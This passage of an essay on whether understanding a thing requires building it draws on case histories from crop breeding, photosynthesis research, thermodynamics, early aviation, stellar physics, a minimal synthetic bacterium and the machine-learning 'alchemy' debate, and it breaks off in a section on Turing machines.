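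In the 1950s Norman Borlaug's team in Mexico began crossing local wheats with descendants of a short Japanese variety, Norin 10. Tall wheat tends to fall over when farmers give it a lot of nitrogen, but short wheat stays upright. The new varieties helped raise India's wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. The breeders knew how plants inherit shortness but not what the genes do. Geneticists didn't show until 1999 that these genes make the plant respond less to gibberellin, a growth hormone.

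A defender of the necessity claim might reply that farmers and breeders do create plants, but they start from a seed that already contains all the machinery of a plant. If sowing wheat counts as creating wheat, then having a child counts as creating intelligence, and the necessity claim becomes trivial. If creating a thing instead means building it from parts, crops are a counterexample to the general principle that nobody gets far in understanding a thing without trying to create it. Gilbert could predict what a field would do without nitrogen, and Biffen could predict the offspring of a cross, though neither was trying to build a plant.

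### How a leaf makes sugar

People can know what wheat needs without understanding how a leaf works. In August 1771 the English chemist Joseph Priestley put a sprig of mint into a closed vessel in which a candle had burned out. Ten days later, another candle burned in the same air. Priestley concluded that plants restore air that flames and animals have spoiled, but his later attempts gave inconsistent results.

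The Dutch physician Jan Ingenhousz explained the inconsistency in 1779. He put leaves under water and saw that they gave off bubbles of oxygen in sunlight but not in the dark. Warmth without light had no such effect, and only the green parts of plants produced the gas. In 1804 Nicolas-Théodore de Saussure of Geneva reported experiments in which he enclosed plants with measured amounts of carbon dioxide. They gained more dry weight than the carbon could account for, so he concluded that water must also become part of the plant. Researchers now had the outline of photosynthesis:

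carbon dioxide + water + light → plant matter + oxygen

The outline did not show whether the oxygen comes from carbon dioxide or water, since both contain it. Many chemists assumed that leaves split carbon dioxide. Around 1930 the microbiologist Cornelis van Niel suggested that the oxygen comes from water, by analogy with bacteria he had studied. These bacteria use hydrogen sulphide where plants use water. They produce sulphur instead of oxygen, and that sulphur must come from the hydrogen sulphide.

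Samuel Ruben, Martin Kamen and two colleagues at Berkeley tested this in 1941 with oxygen-18, a heavy form of oxygen that makes up about 0.20 per cent of the oxygen in nature. They put algae in water containing 0.85 per cent oxygen-18. The dissolved carbonate, which supplied the algae with carbon dioxide, started at the natural level and rose to 0.41 per cent after 45 minutes as it picked up heavy oxygen from the water. The oxygen gas the algae released contained 0.84 per cent, almost the same as the water. When the team put extra oxygen-18 into the carbonate instead, the gas stayed near 0.20 per cent, so the oxygen evidently came from the water.

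The same approach revealed what happens to the carbon. Ruben and Kamen had discovered carbon-14, a long-lived radioactive form of carbon, in 1940. After the war, Melvin Calvin, Andrew Benson and James Bassham used it at Berkeley to follow carbon through living algae:

1. They kept algae in a flat glass vessel under bright light until photosynthesis was running steadily.
2. They injected bicarbonate containing carbon-14, which algae use in almost the same way as ordinary carbon.
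3. After a chosen time, from a few seconds to several minutes, they opened a tap and let the algae fall into hot alcohol, which killed them and stopped the reactions.
4. They put a drop of the extract on a sheet of paper and let one solvent creep across it, then turned the sheet and used a second solvent. Different compounds travelled different distances and ended up in different places.
5. They laid the paper on X-ray film, which darkened wherever a compound contained carbon-14.
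6. They identified the compounds and compared the films from different times.

After a minute of photosynthesis, the carbon-14 had reached many compounds, but after only a few seconds, most of it was in one, phosphoglyceric acid. Because that compound has three carbon atoms, the team looked for a two-carbon compound that carbon dioxide might join, but they couldn't find one.

They made progress by changing the algae's conditions. When they switched off the light, phosphoglyceric acid built up and the level of a five-carbon compound, ribulose bisphosphate, fell. When they cut the supply of carbon dioxide instead, the opposite happened. Both results make sense if carbon dioxide joins the five-carbon compound, which then splits into two molecules of phosphoglyceric acid, and if the algae need energy from light to turn these back into the five-carbon compound.

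Three molecules of carbon dioxide combine with three five-carbon molecules, and their 18 carbon atoms end up in six three-carbon molecules. One of the six leaves the cycle, and the plant makes it into sugar and other compounds. The other five have the 15 carbon atoms needed to rebuild the three five-carbon molecules and start again. The team published the full cycle in 1954. They had found it by intervening in a natural specimen, and they could say what would change if the light or the carbon dioxide ran out.

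Some chemists had tried to reproduce photosynthesis in the meantime. In 1870 Adolf von Baeyer had guessed that leaves turn carbon dioxide into formaldehyde and then link it into sugar. In the 1920s Edward Baly's group in Liverpool reported making both substances by shining light on carbon dioxide and water in glass vessels. Other laboratories couldn't repeat the results, and the Berkeley work later showed that leaves take a different route. The 2014 reply therefore can't strictly be defended by saying that nobody was trying to imitate photosynthesis while understanding of it grew. But the attempts contributed little to that understanding, which Calvin's team advanced using algae, paper chromatography and radioactive carbon.

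The second participant is roughly right that photovoltaic panels came late, although the effect behind them was known before most of the science of farming. Edmond Becquerel discovered in 1839 that light can produce a voltage, a year before Liebig's book came out. Bell Laboratories made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, the same year the full carbon cycle was worked out. The cell turned about 6 per cent of the sunlight that hit it into electricity.

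### The vesicles of 1974

Leaves power the carbon cycle partly with ATP, a molecule that carries energy around cells. Cells make ATP by adding a phosphate group to a related molecule, ADP, and release energy when they remove it again. Chloroplasts make ATP using light, while mitochondria, the compartments where cells burn food, use the energy from that food. Building helped researchers settle how chloroplasts and mitochondria make ATP.

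Most biochemists expected to find an energy-rich chemical that passed its energy to ATP. They had a good precedent in Efraim Racker's finding that cells make some of their ATP through such a compound while breaking down sugar (Schatz 1996, *Efraim Racker*). Researchers looked for a similar compound in mitochondria for years without success.

In 1961 the British biochemist Peter Mitchell proposed that there was no such compound. He argued that cells use energy from light or food to pump protons (hydrogen atoms without their electrons) across a membrane. The protons build up on one side, and cells make ATP as the protons flow back, much as a dam generates electricity when water flows through a turbine. Three laboratories soon claimed to have disproved this by isolating the missing chemical, according to LON-CAPA's *Peter Mitchell*, an obituary by the biochemist Antony Crofts.

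Early support for Mitchell's theory came from parts of real plants. *An update of the chemiosmotic theory as suggested by possible proton currents* highlights the "acid bath experiment" that André Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe reported in 1966. They soaked chloroplast membranes in acid at about pH 4, then quickly moved them to an alkaline solution at about pH 8, all in the dark. Protons flowed out of the acidic interior, and the membranes made ATP.

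The energy available is easy to estimate. Each pH unit is a tenfold difference in proton concentration, and at room temperature it is worth about 1.36 kilocalories per mole of protons. A difference of four units gives

4 × 1.36 ≈ 5.5 kilocalories per mole

Making a mole of ATP in a cell takes roughly 12 kilocalories. A difference of four pH units provides about 5.5 kilocalories per mole of protons, so it could supply enough energy if the cell used at least three protons for each ATP.

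Sceptics could still suspect that chloroplast membranes contained the missing chemical. Racker and the biologist Walther Stoeckenius addressed this doubt in 1974 by building a system from parts that had never worked together. They made vesicles, tiny bubbles of fatty membrane, and put two proteins into them. One was an ATP-making enzyme from cow hearts. The other was bacteriorhodopsin, a purple protein from a salt-loving bacterium. *Functions of a New Photoreceptor Membrane* (Oesterhelt and Stoeckenius, 1973) had shown that bacteria containing this protein maintain a difference in proton concentration across their membranes in the light, even when starved.

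When Racker and Stoeckenius turned on the light, protons moved into the vesicles and ATP appeared, as Macmillan's *Can a proton gradient drive the synthesis of ATP?* describes. In the dark, the proton concentration went back to its starting level and the vesicles made no ATP. A bacterial pump and a cow enzyme were very unlikely to share an undiscovered chemical that carried energy from one to the other, so the simplest explanation was that the protons carried the energy.

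Neither man had expected much, because both proteins had to end up facing the right way, but they were lucky. *Overcoming Protein Orientation Mismatch Enables Efficient Nanoscale Light-Driven ATP Production* explains that bacteriorhodopsin added to ready-made vesicles mostly pumps protons inwards, the direction the enzyme needs to make ATP on the outside.

Schatz says the experiment convinced even the most stubborn sceptics. He is probably being somewhat generous, since he had worked in Racker's laboratory and was a close friend, but Crofts also credits the rebuilt vesicles with persuading most biochemists. Crofts adds that photosynthesis researchers had accepted Mitchell's idea earlier, perhaps because of Jagendorf's experiments on chloroplasts. The vesicles qualify the agriculture analogy, because rebuilding part of the mechanism made the case much stronger and ended a long argument. But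 this falls well short of showing that rebuilding part of the mechanism was necessary to understand it, let alone trying to build a whole photosynthetic cell.

Racker and Stoeckenius also didn't know how the enzyme in their working vesicles used a flow of protons to make ATP. Paul Boyer proposed that part of the enzyme rotates, changing the shape of the sites where ATP forms. In 1994, John Walker's group published a detailed structure of the cow enzyme that fitted this idea, and in 1997 a Japanese team attached a glowing filament to the central part of a bacterial version and watched it turn. Researchers learned this by looking closely at natural enzymes, more than twenty years after Racker and Stoeckenius had built a working system from them.

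Racker had run into another limit of rebuilding in earlier work on sugar. He and his colleagues studied how sugar breaks down in extracts from tumour cells, and found that the process continued only if some enzyme kept splitting ATP. But cells contain many enzymes that split ATP, and the researchers couldn't tell from the extracts which one played this role in a living cell. A rebuilt system can show that a set of parts is enough to produce an effect, but not whether a cell uses the same parts to produce it.

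### What later builders added

Other researchers have since replaced the bacterial pump. *Light-driven production of ATP catalysed by F0F1-ATP synthase* (1998) describes a membrane with artificial light-driven pumping that made ATP against an energy barrier of about 12 kilocalories per mole. It made at least seven molecules of ATP for every hundred photons absorbed. Racker and Stoeckenius's combination of a light-driven proton pump and the ATP-making enzyme is now by far the most common way to make ATP in synthetic cells, according to the review *Let There be Light!*.

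Builders have also tried to improve on the carbon cycle. In plants, the enzyme Rubisco attaches carbon dioxide to the five-carbon compound, but it handles only about three molecules a second and often attaches oxygen instead. Plants may lose up to 30 per cent of the energy they gain from photosynthesis in dealing with these errors, according to *In vitro demonstration and in planta characterization of a condensed, reverse TCA*.

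In 2016 Tobias Erb's group published an alternative that doesn't use Rubisco, called the CETCH cycle after three of the compounds in it. They assembled 17 enzymes from various organisms, including three of their own design, and spent four years adjusting them, as RIPE's *Hacking Photosynthesis* recounts. *Synthetic biology in plants* puts the cycle's efficiency at up to five times that of the common natural pathway. That comparison is somewhat favorable to CETCH, because its enzymes were in a test tube, while the natural pathway runs inside an organism that also has to keep itself alive.

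Still, by building CETCH, researchers learned that a set of reactions evolution had never put together could fix carbon, meaning build carbon dioxide into larger molecules. Calvin's team discovered how plants fix carbon, but they could not tell from plants whether a quite different set of reactions would also work. Building is often the most direct way to answer that sort of question, which is enough to support the usefulness claim.

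The artificial chloroplasts that Erb's group made in 2020 combined a version of this cycle with membranes from spinach, in droplets about 90 micrometres across. The Max Planck Society reported that they fixed carbon dioxide a hundred times faster than earlier synthetic-biology approaches, but the amounts were still tiny. *Environmental Impact of Synthetic Cell Technology* gives their output as about 47 micromoles of glycolate per litre in 90 minutes. Glycolate contains two carbon atoms, so each molecule takes two molecules of carbon dioxide:

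47 × 2 / 1.5 ≈ 63 micromoles of carbon dioxide per litre per hour

That is about 2.8 milligrams. Nobody had kept such a system running for weeks. One difficulty is that the spinach membranes wear out, although *A microgel-stabilized, light-controlled artificial energy supply module for efficient biosynthesis* describes a gel that keeps them making ATP for at least 96 hours.

Some designs now work in living cells. In *One-carbon fixation via the synthetic reductive glycine pathway*, Dronsella, Orsi and colleagues (2025) put a different synthetic pathway into a bacterium and got a higher yield than with the Calvin cycle. The bacterium lived on formate, a simple one-carbon compound, so this was not photosynthesis. CETCH has been harder to move from the test tube into living cells. Erb compared this to fitting a new engine into an existing car, and the recent review *Microbial CO2 bioconversion*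 still describes the task as challenging.

*Improving cell-free metabolism through direct integration of artificial respiratory chains* (Jarman, Bohra and colleagues, July 2026) reported a way for CETCH to recover some of its own energy. One enzyme in the cycle passed electrons straight to oxygen, which wasted their energy. The team replaced it with a chain of proteins that sends the electrons through a membrane, pumps protons and makes ATP, as Mitchell had proposed for natural cells. A simpler version of the chain, without the ATP-making step, also sped up the cycle. Under the best conditions, the cycle with this simpler chain produced 58 per cent more glycolate for the same total amount of enzyme, even though four proteins had replaced one.

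The ATP-making version recovered only about 1 per cent of the ATP theoretically available from that step. When the team ran the whole cycle with it, they added gramicidin, which makes membranes leak protons and should have stopped the chain from making ATP. Instead, glycolate production went up. Jarman and colleagues suggest that the leak may have made it easier for the pump to run, or may have stopped the ATP-making enzyme from running backwards and using up ATP. They had chosen every component of the system and still had to guess why it behaved as it did, which is further evidence against the sufficiency claim. The result also supports the usefulness claim, since they wouldn't have found the puzzle without building the system.

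These systems are at most partial reconstructions, and their builders relied heavily on what others had learned from leaves, algae, bacteria and cow hearts.

### Changing the plant instead

Crop scientists have tried to improve photosynthesis inside living plants. In bright sun, leaves protect themselves by turning excess light into heat. When a cloud passes over, they take several minutes to switch this protection off, and they waste light in the meantime. Researchers in the RIPE project, based at the University of Illinois, changed three genes in tobacco to speed up the switch. In field trials reported in 2016, the plants grew 14 to 20 per cent heavier.

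The same change in soybeans raised seed yields by up to 33 per cent in a 2020 field trial. In RIPE's article, Stephen Long, the project's director, describes getting 20 per cent more food from soybeans with improved photosynthesis, with no loss of protein. But in the next season's trial, after a storm knocked plants over, the researchers found no clear gain in yield. A separate group made the equivalent change in thale cress, a small weed that geneticists often study, and the plants grew less than normal.

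Results from other changes are mixed too. *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications* describes tobacco that produced 20 per cent more biomass in field trials when given a shorter route for dealing with Rubisco's mistakes, and rice that yielded more grain with a similar shortcut. Another project is trying to give rice the system that maize uses to concentrate carbon dioxide around Rubisco. In 2020 its researchers reported that putting five maize genes into rice barely changed the yield.

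The failures are informative because the researchers had good reasons to expect success. They knew what the genes did and could measure the effect on photosynthesis, but they couldn't reliably predict how that would affect the growth of a whole plant in a particular field. They discovered this gap by altering living plants, much as Calvin's team had learned about the carbon cycle by turning off the light.

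## Other sciences in which building came first, last or never

Farming supports one side of the argument, but the other side could cite the steam engine, which engineers built and ran for more than a century before anyone had a good theory of it. A fairer comparison includes other kinds of cases too. In powered flight, building and theory advanced together. Physicists worked out what powers the stars before anyone set off a fusion explosion, and biologists built a bacterium with a pared-down genome without knowing what nearly a third of its genes do.

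### Steam engines

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built an engine that pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam to leave a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Seventeenth-century experimenters had already discovered that air has weight, though historians disagree about how much of their work Newcomen knew.

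About fifty years later James Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, was repairing a model of Newcomen's engine and noticed how much steam it used. The cold water cooled the cylinder as well as the steam, so the next steam to enter had to reheat the metal. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot. He understood why this saved coal, but neither he nor anyone else could work out how efficient an engine could be.

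In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot wrote in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* that the theory of steam engines was "very little understood" and that people were still trying to improve the engines "almost by chance". He wanted to know whether there was a limit to the work an engine could get from heat, and whether air or alcohol vapour might do better than steam. He began by observing that an engine needs somewhere cold as well as somewhere hot, because it produces work only as heat passes from the hot place to the cold one. An ideal engine could also run in reverse, using work to carry heat from the cold place back to the hot one.

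Suppose a reversible engine gets 16 units of work from a certain amount of heat, and an inventor claims to get 20 units from the same heat by using alcohol vapour. Someone could use 16 of those 20 units to run the reversible engine backwards and return the heat to the furnace. That would leave 4 units of work without using up any heat, and the process could be repeated forever. Carnot took perpetual motion to be impossible, so the inventor must be wrong. No engine can get more work from the same heat than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures, whatever fluid it uses.

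Carnot thought of heat as a fluid that passes through an engine undiminished, like water over a mill wheel. In fact some of the heat turns into work. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson repaired the argument around 1850, and it leads to a simple limit, with temperatures measured from absolute zero:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

With a boiler at 100 °C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 kelvin), an engine can turn at most 1 − 313/373, or 16 per cent, of its heat into work. If the boiler is at 200 °C, the limit is 34 per cent. An engineer who knew this formula could predict that hotter steam would raise the limit and that a different fluid at the same temperatures would not.

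Sadi Carnot's question about how heat produces motion came from steam engines, but less of his answer did. He complained that people had studied the process only in machines, where its principles are hard to recognise, and he wanted a theory that did not depend on any mechanism. Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, traces two of his main ideas to his father, Lazare Carnot, who had published a general theory of ordinary machines in 1783. Lazare had argued that machines waste least when their parts never collide abruptly, and that such smooth movements can run equally well in reverse. Sadi applied the same reasoning to sudden jumps in temperature. Norton thinks nobody can know whether Sadi would have found his theory without his father's.

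Carnot also pointed out that heat drives winds, rain and volcanoes, but nobody could vary the heat driving a storm to see what changed. Engines were the main route to thermodynamics, but observations of living bodies also contributed. In 1840 Julius Robert Mayer, a German doctor on a ship in Java, noticed that the blood in sailors' veins was unusually red. He reasoned that their bodies were burning less food to keep warm in the hot climate. Two years later he published an early version of the principle that heat and work can turn into each other, which is one of the two main principles of thermodynamics.

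### Powered flight

People who wanted to fly could watch birds, but it is hard to change one feature of a bird's wing while keeping the rest the same. Early theory was misleading because it greatly underestimated lift. A rule that eighteenth-century writers derived from Newton's work gives only about a thirty-sixth of the lift that modern theory gives for an ideal thin wing tilted at 5 degrees. In the early 1800s the English landowner George Cayley measured the lift on a surface at the end of a whirling arm and found far more than the rule predicted.

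By 1900 designers were estimating lift with a formula based on measurements:

lift = *k* × wing area × airspeed² × *C*

Here *C* depends on the wing's shape and angle, and *k* is a constant for the pressure of moving air. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Ohio, used a traditional value of 0.005 for *k* and took *C* from a table by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated.

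That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box about six feet long with a fan at one end, and tested as many as 200 small metal wings in it. Their balance, which they made from hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes, compared the lift on each wing with the push of the same wind on flat plates, so they could find *C* without knowing *k*. The tunnel results and their glider measurements together showed that *k* should be about 0.0033. For a wing of 290 square feet at 20 miles per hour, with a *C* of 0.5, the two values give

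0.005 × 290 × 20² × 0.5 = 290 pounds

0.0033 × 290 × 20² × 0.5 ≈ 191 pounds

The Wrights found that Lilienthal's table was fairly accurate, but only for wings shaped like his. They also found that long, narrow wings lift better than short, wide ones, so they made their next glider's wings longer and narrower.

The Wright brothers could not have learned everything from their wind tunnel. They had found in flight that twisting the wings to bank the glider sometimes turned it the wrong way, because the wing with more lift also has more drag. They fixed this with a movable rudder in 1902, and in December 1903 their powered aeroplane flew for 59 seconds.

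The Wrights managed all this without a good explanation of why wings lift. In Germany Martin Kutta had begun to work one out in 1902, with Lilienthal's gliders in mind, and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia published a general law in 1906:

lift per metre of wing = air density × airspeed × circulation

Circulation is roughly the difference between the speeds of the air above and below the wing, multiplied by the wing's width from front to back. By 1918 Ludwig Prandtl's group in Göttingen had extended the theory to wings of finite length. Air spills round the tips and reduces the lift, which explains why long, narrow wings do better. Gliders came before a usable theory of lift, but work on the theory had begun before the first aeroplane flew.

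### Stars

Many nineteenth-century physicists thought that the Sun shone because it was slowly shrinking. Shrinking could have powered it for only some tens of millions of years, and geologists thought the Earth was older than that. In 1920 Francis Aston's measurements showed that four hydrogen atoms weigh slightly more than one helium atom. The astronomer Arthur Eddington quickly saw that if stars turn hydrogen into helium, about 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass disappears, and by Einstein's *E* = *mc*² it must come out as energy.

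The Sun's mass is about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, and it gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second. Fusing a tenth of its mass would release

0.1 × 2 × 10³⁰ × 0.007 × (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁴ joules

which is enough for about 10 billion years.

Eddington could not explain how hydrogen fuses at the temperatures inside stars, and other physicists took two decades to work out the steps. Cecilia Payne's analysis of starlight in 1925 indicated that stars are mostly hydrogen. In 1928 George Gamow and others showed that particles can sometimes pass through a barrier they don't have the energy to climb over. In 1939 Hans Bethe set out the main chains of reactions that turn hydrogen into helium. He was wrong about which chain produces most of the Sun's energy, but physicists corrected that with better measurements of the reactions and models of the Sun. Underground detectors have since picked up particles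 from both chains.

The first fusion explosions came in the early 1950s, too late to have helped Bethe. But physicists had already partly rebuilt the process in the laboratory, though nobody was trying to make a star. At Cambridge in 1934, Mark Oliphant, Paul Harteck and Ernest Rutherford fused nuclei of heavy hydrogen by firing them at a target, and Bethe relied on laboratory measurements of nuclear reactions.

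Eddington also said in 1920 that this knowledge brought people a little closer to controlling this energy for the good of the human race, "or for its suicide". His remark anticipates the other worry in the 2014 thread, that people who understand something better will be more likely to make it.

### A cell with 473 genes

A team at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States had reason to build a bacterium, even though biologists can manipulate existing ones fairly easily. The team wanted to find a smallest set of genes that could keep a cell alive, and existing methods gave conflicting answers. Two of the first bacterial genomes sequenced had 256 genes in common, but disrupting the genes of one of those bacteria suggested that about 375 were essential.

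Neither number was enough to show how to build a cell. Two genes can do the same essential job, so a cell can survive losing either one but not both. Biologists who disrupt genes one at a time may conclude that neither is needed and leave both out.

In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (2016), Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues started with a synthetic copy of a bacterium's genome, which had 901 genes, and used existing knowledge to choose 471 to keep. They divided the new design into eight segments and tested each one in an otherwise unchanged genome. Only one of the eight produced living cells, and those grew poorly.

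The team returned to the larger cell to find out what had gone wrong. They inserted a piece of DNA at random places in its genome and collected about 80,000 colonies, each with a single insertion. They noted which genes the insertions had interrupted, let the cells multiply for more than 40 generations, and looked again. A gene was evidently essential if they had found no damaging insertions in it at all, and nonessential if insertions in it were still common at the end. Another 229 genes were in between, because cells with insertions in them survived at first but grew too slowly to keep up with the others. Hutchison and colleagues called these genes quasi-essential, and had left too many of them out of the first design.

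After three more rounds of designing, building and testing, Hutchison and colleagues had a bacterium called JCVI-syn3.0. It had 473 genes and a smaller genome than any natural organism known to reproduce on its own. Its population doubled in about three hours, compared with one hour for its parent. They could not give a specific function for 149 of the genes. They knew the general function of 84, such as carrying something across the membrane, but had no reliable idea what the other 65 did.

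That is strong evidence against the sufficiency claim. The team had chosen every gene and made the DNA chemically, yet they couldn't explain many of the genes. This also wasn't full creation, because they put the genome into an existing bacterial cell, which already had the machinery to read it.

Much of what biologists have learned about the mystery genes since then came from comparing them with genes in other organisms. *Unknown unknowns* (Danchin and Fang, 2016) looked for missing functions by thinking about the cell as an engineer would. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) compared the sequences and predicted shapes of 56 still-unexplained proteins with those of known proteins. It found informative similarities for 16, though experiments have yet to confirm what these proteins do. One resembles an antidote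 that some bacteria make against their own toxin. The builders had removed the gene for the toxin, so the antidote should be useless, but cells without this protein still grow less well. It may have a second function that nobody has identified.

The small genome has also made the cell easier to study. JCVI-syn3.0 grew into odd filaments and bubbles, but *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* describes how a different design for one of the genome's eight segments restored a more regular shape. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, then simulated the full life cycle of a version with a few more genes. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real cell's, which takes about 105 minutes.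 The match is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had used measurements of real cells to refine the model. Such models still let researchers change one thing at a time. In *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten (2026) varied the number and speed of the protein complexes that form loops in DNA, to see how these help the cell separate two copies of its chromosome.

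### Machine learning as alchemy

AI researchers have argued about these histories too. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of Berkeley won an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper they had written a decade earlier. In his acceptance speech Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy, because it relied on tricks that worked well but nobody understood. One was batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the numbers inside a network during training. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, also compares early cryptography to alchemy. It means cryptography before Claude Shannon gave the field a mathematical theory in the 1940s and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published, in 1976, their method for agreeing on secret keys in public.

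Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, found the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he replied that artefacts have "almost always preceded" the theory of how they work. His examples were the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and data communication, and the computer. He wrote that attacking machine learning for its lack of theory was like criticising Watt for not being Carnot.

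The steam engine is LeCun's best example of building coming first. Scholars had studied light and lenses for centuries before the telescope appeared in 1608, although Johannes Kepler didn't explain how telescopes work until three years later. Information theory did come after radio, as LeCun wrote, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations had implied in the 1860s that radio waves could exist, about two decades before Heinrich Hertz produced any. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer on paper in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

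LeCun explains the pattern by saying that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up complex ones only when these become practically important. If that is right, building comes first because it attracts theorists' attention, and something else could attract it instead. Philosophers and psychologists were interested in minds long before there were computers. In a stronger argument, LeCun recalled that researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years because they had no mathematical guarantee that training would succeed, despite ample evidence that it often did. This is a good reason to start building without a theory, but it doesn't show that theorists can't make progress until something has been built.

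The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, wrote that he and Rahimi mainly wanted "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories", meaning controlled experiments like those in physics. Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, agreed that alchemical methods speed up research and solve immediate problems. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* describes a later proposal from Rahimi and several colleagues to delete parts of an algorithm one at a time and check whether the rest still works. Lawes and Gilbert had done much the same with nutrients at Rothamsted. Neither side claimed that building a working system is enough to understand it.

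Similar comparisons are still popular. In an interview by MIT's Poggio Lab, the interviewer credits the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio with the idea that AI is now where electricity was after Volta but before Maxwell. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google agrees, and compares AI to the steam engine before Ludwig Boltzmann explained heat through the motion of molecules. Volta's battery, announced in 1800, mattered to science mostly as a tool. It gave experimenters a steady current, and in 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted found that such a current moves a compass needle. If AI systems are like batteries, researchers will learn from them by experimenting with them, which supports the usefulness claim. Both comparisons also depend on the assumption that an explanatory theory will follow, but alchemists had many working recipes too, and no theory ever explained how to make gold in a furnace.

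### What case histories cannot show

Several famous machines came before their theories, but most people who made famous discoveries about nature, such as the circulation of the blood or the inheritance of traits in peas, built nothing of the kind they were studying, so the choice of examples affects which order seems typical. If building came first in half of all sciences, it would come first in all five of a random sample only one time in 32 ((1/2)⁵). But LeCun did not pick his five examples at random, so even if building had come first in all five, that would have been little evidence that it usually does. The four cases above were chosen to differ, so they show only that each order is possible.

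Whether theory or building came first can also depend on what counts as a theory. Cayley understood a good deal about wings a century before the Wrights, while Prandtl's theory came well after them. A historian could reasonably place aerodynamics before or after the aeroplane.

A deeper problem is that nobody records the theories that building prevented. Once engines were at work all over Britain, a physicist curious about heat had every reason to think about engines and little reason to study it any other way. Mayer's sailors suggest that another approach was possible for at least part of the subject, but nobody knows how far it would have led without engines or how long it would have taken. Even the theories people did find could easily have been lost. MacTutor recounts that Carnot's contemporaries almost completely ignored his work for eight years. When he died during a cholera epidemic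 in 1832, people burned nearly all his papers with his other belongings, as was the custom.

### When building matters most

With those limits in mind, it helps to ask the same questions about each case.

| Case | Was there a natural specimen? | Could people manipulate it? | What could they predict before building? | What did building reveal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines | Only loosely, in winds and storms | No | That air would push a piston into a vacuum, but not the limit on efficiency | How much heat engines waste, which raised the question of a limit |
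| Powered flight | Birds, bats and insects | Only crudely | Lift, but about three times too much for the 1901 glider | Errors in the lift calculations, and the problem of controlling turns |
| Stars | The Sun and other stars | No, but physicists could reproduce some nuclear reactions | The source of the energy and the main reactions | Nobody has built a star; laboratory reactions helped with the details |
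| Minimal cell | Bacteria | Yes | A list of genes, which failed in seven of eight segments | That the list was too short, and that many necessary genes had no known function |

The table suggests that building matters most where nature offers nothing people can experiment on. Steam engines, which do not occur in nature, fit this pattern well. Farming fits too, since people could alter soil and cross plants, and they learned a great deal without building a plant. Flight falls in between, because people could easily observe birds but could not run controlled tests on their wings.

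Stars are an apparent counterexample because physicists explained them without being able to manipulate them. Instead, physicists could experiment on the nuclear reactions separately and compare huge numbers of stars with different masses and ages.

The minimal cell poses the opposite difficulty, because the team had a bacterium they could manipulate and still learned something important by building. They were asking whether a certain set of genes was enough for life, and disrupting genes one at a time could not settle that. Racker and Stoeckenius had faced the same kind of question about protons and ATP. In both cases, though, much of the explanation came from experiments on natural parts or living cells.

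The pattern needed two amendments to fit four cases, so it should be tested on another. No natural laser was known, so by this pattern building should have come before theory. But in work from 1916 and 1917, Einstein described the process behind lasers, in which light prompts an atom to emit more light of the same kind. The first laser was not built until 1960. Physicists could describe the process first because they already had well-tested ideas about light and atoms to reason from. The pattern therefore holds only where no such theory is available.

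Nobody has a theory of intelligence as well tested as that. But unlike the heat-engine builders, people who study intelligence have plenty of natural specimens, which vary widely and which they can manipulate to some extent. Building should therefore matter more for understanding intelligence than it did for farming, but less than it did for heat. How much less depends mainly on what researchers can change in a living brain and how often they need to know whether a set of parts is enough to produce intelligence.

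## What mathematics has shown about intelligence, and what it missed

Even without a well-tested theory of intelligence, mathematicians have proved a good deal about calculating, predicting, learning and acting, much of it before any machine could do those things well. From about 2012, engineers trained neural networks that learned much better than the standard theory could explain.

### Turing's clerk

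In 1936 a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. Alan Turing, a young mathematician at Cambridge, was working on David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical method could decide, for any mathematical statement, if a proof of it exists. To show that no method could, Turing had to define a mechanical method, so he considered what a person does when calculating on squared paper. The person can distinguish only a limited number of symbols, take in only a few squares at a glance, and be in only a limited number of "states of mind". The next step depends on the symbols in view and the current state.

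Turing's imaginary machine works in the same way, with a paper tape and a table of rules. This table adds one to a binary number, starting from the right-hand digit:

- If the square holds a 1, write 0 and move one square to the left.
- If the square holds a 0 or is blank, write 1 and stop.

Given 1011 (eleven), the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 before them to a 1, which gives 1100 (twelve). Turing then described a universal machine, which can read any other machine's table from its tape and do whatever that machine does.

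He also proved that there are some questions no such machine can answer. The proof now given in textbooks supposes that a program called Checker could read any program and report whether that program would eventually stop when given its own text. Someone could then write a program called Contrary that runs Checker on whatever program it receives, then runs forever if Checker reports "stops" and stops if Checker reports "runs forever". Given its own text, Contrary would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so Checker can't exist.

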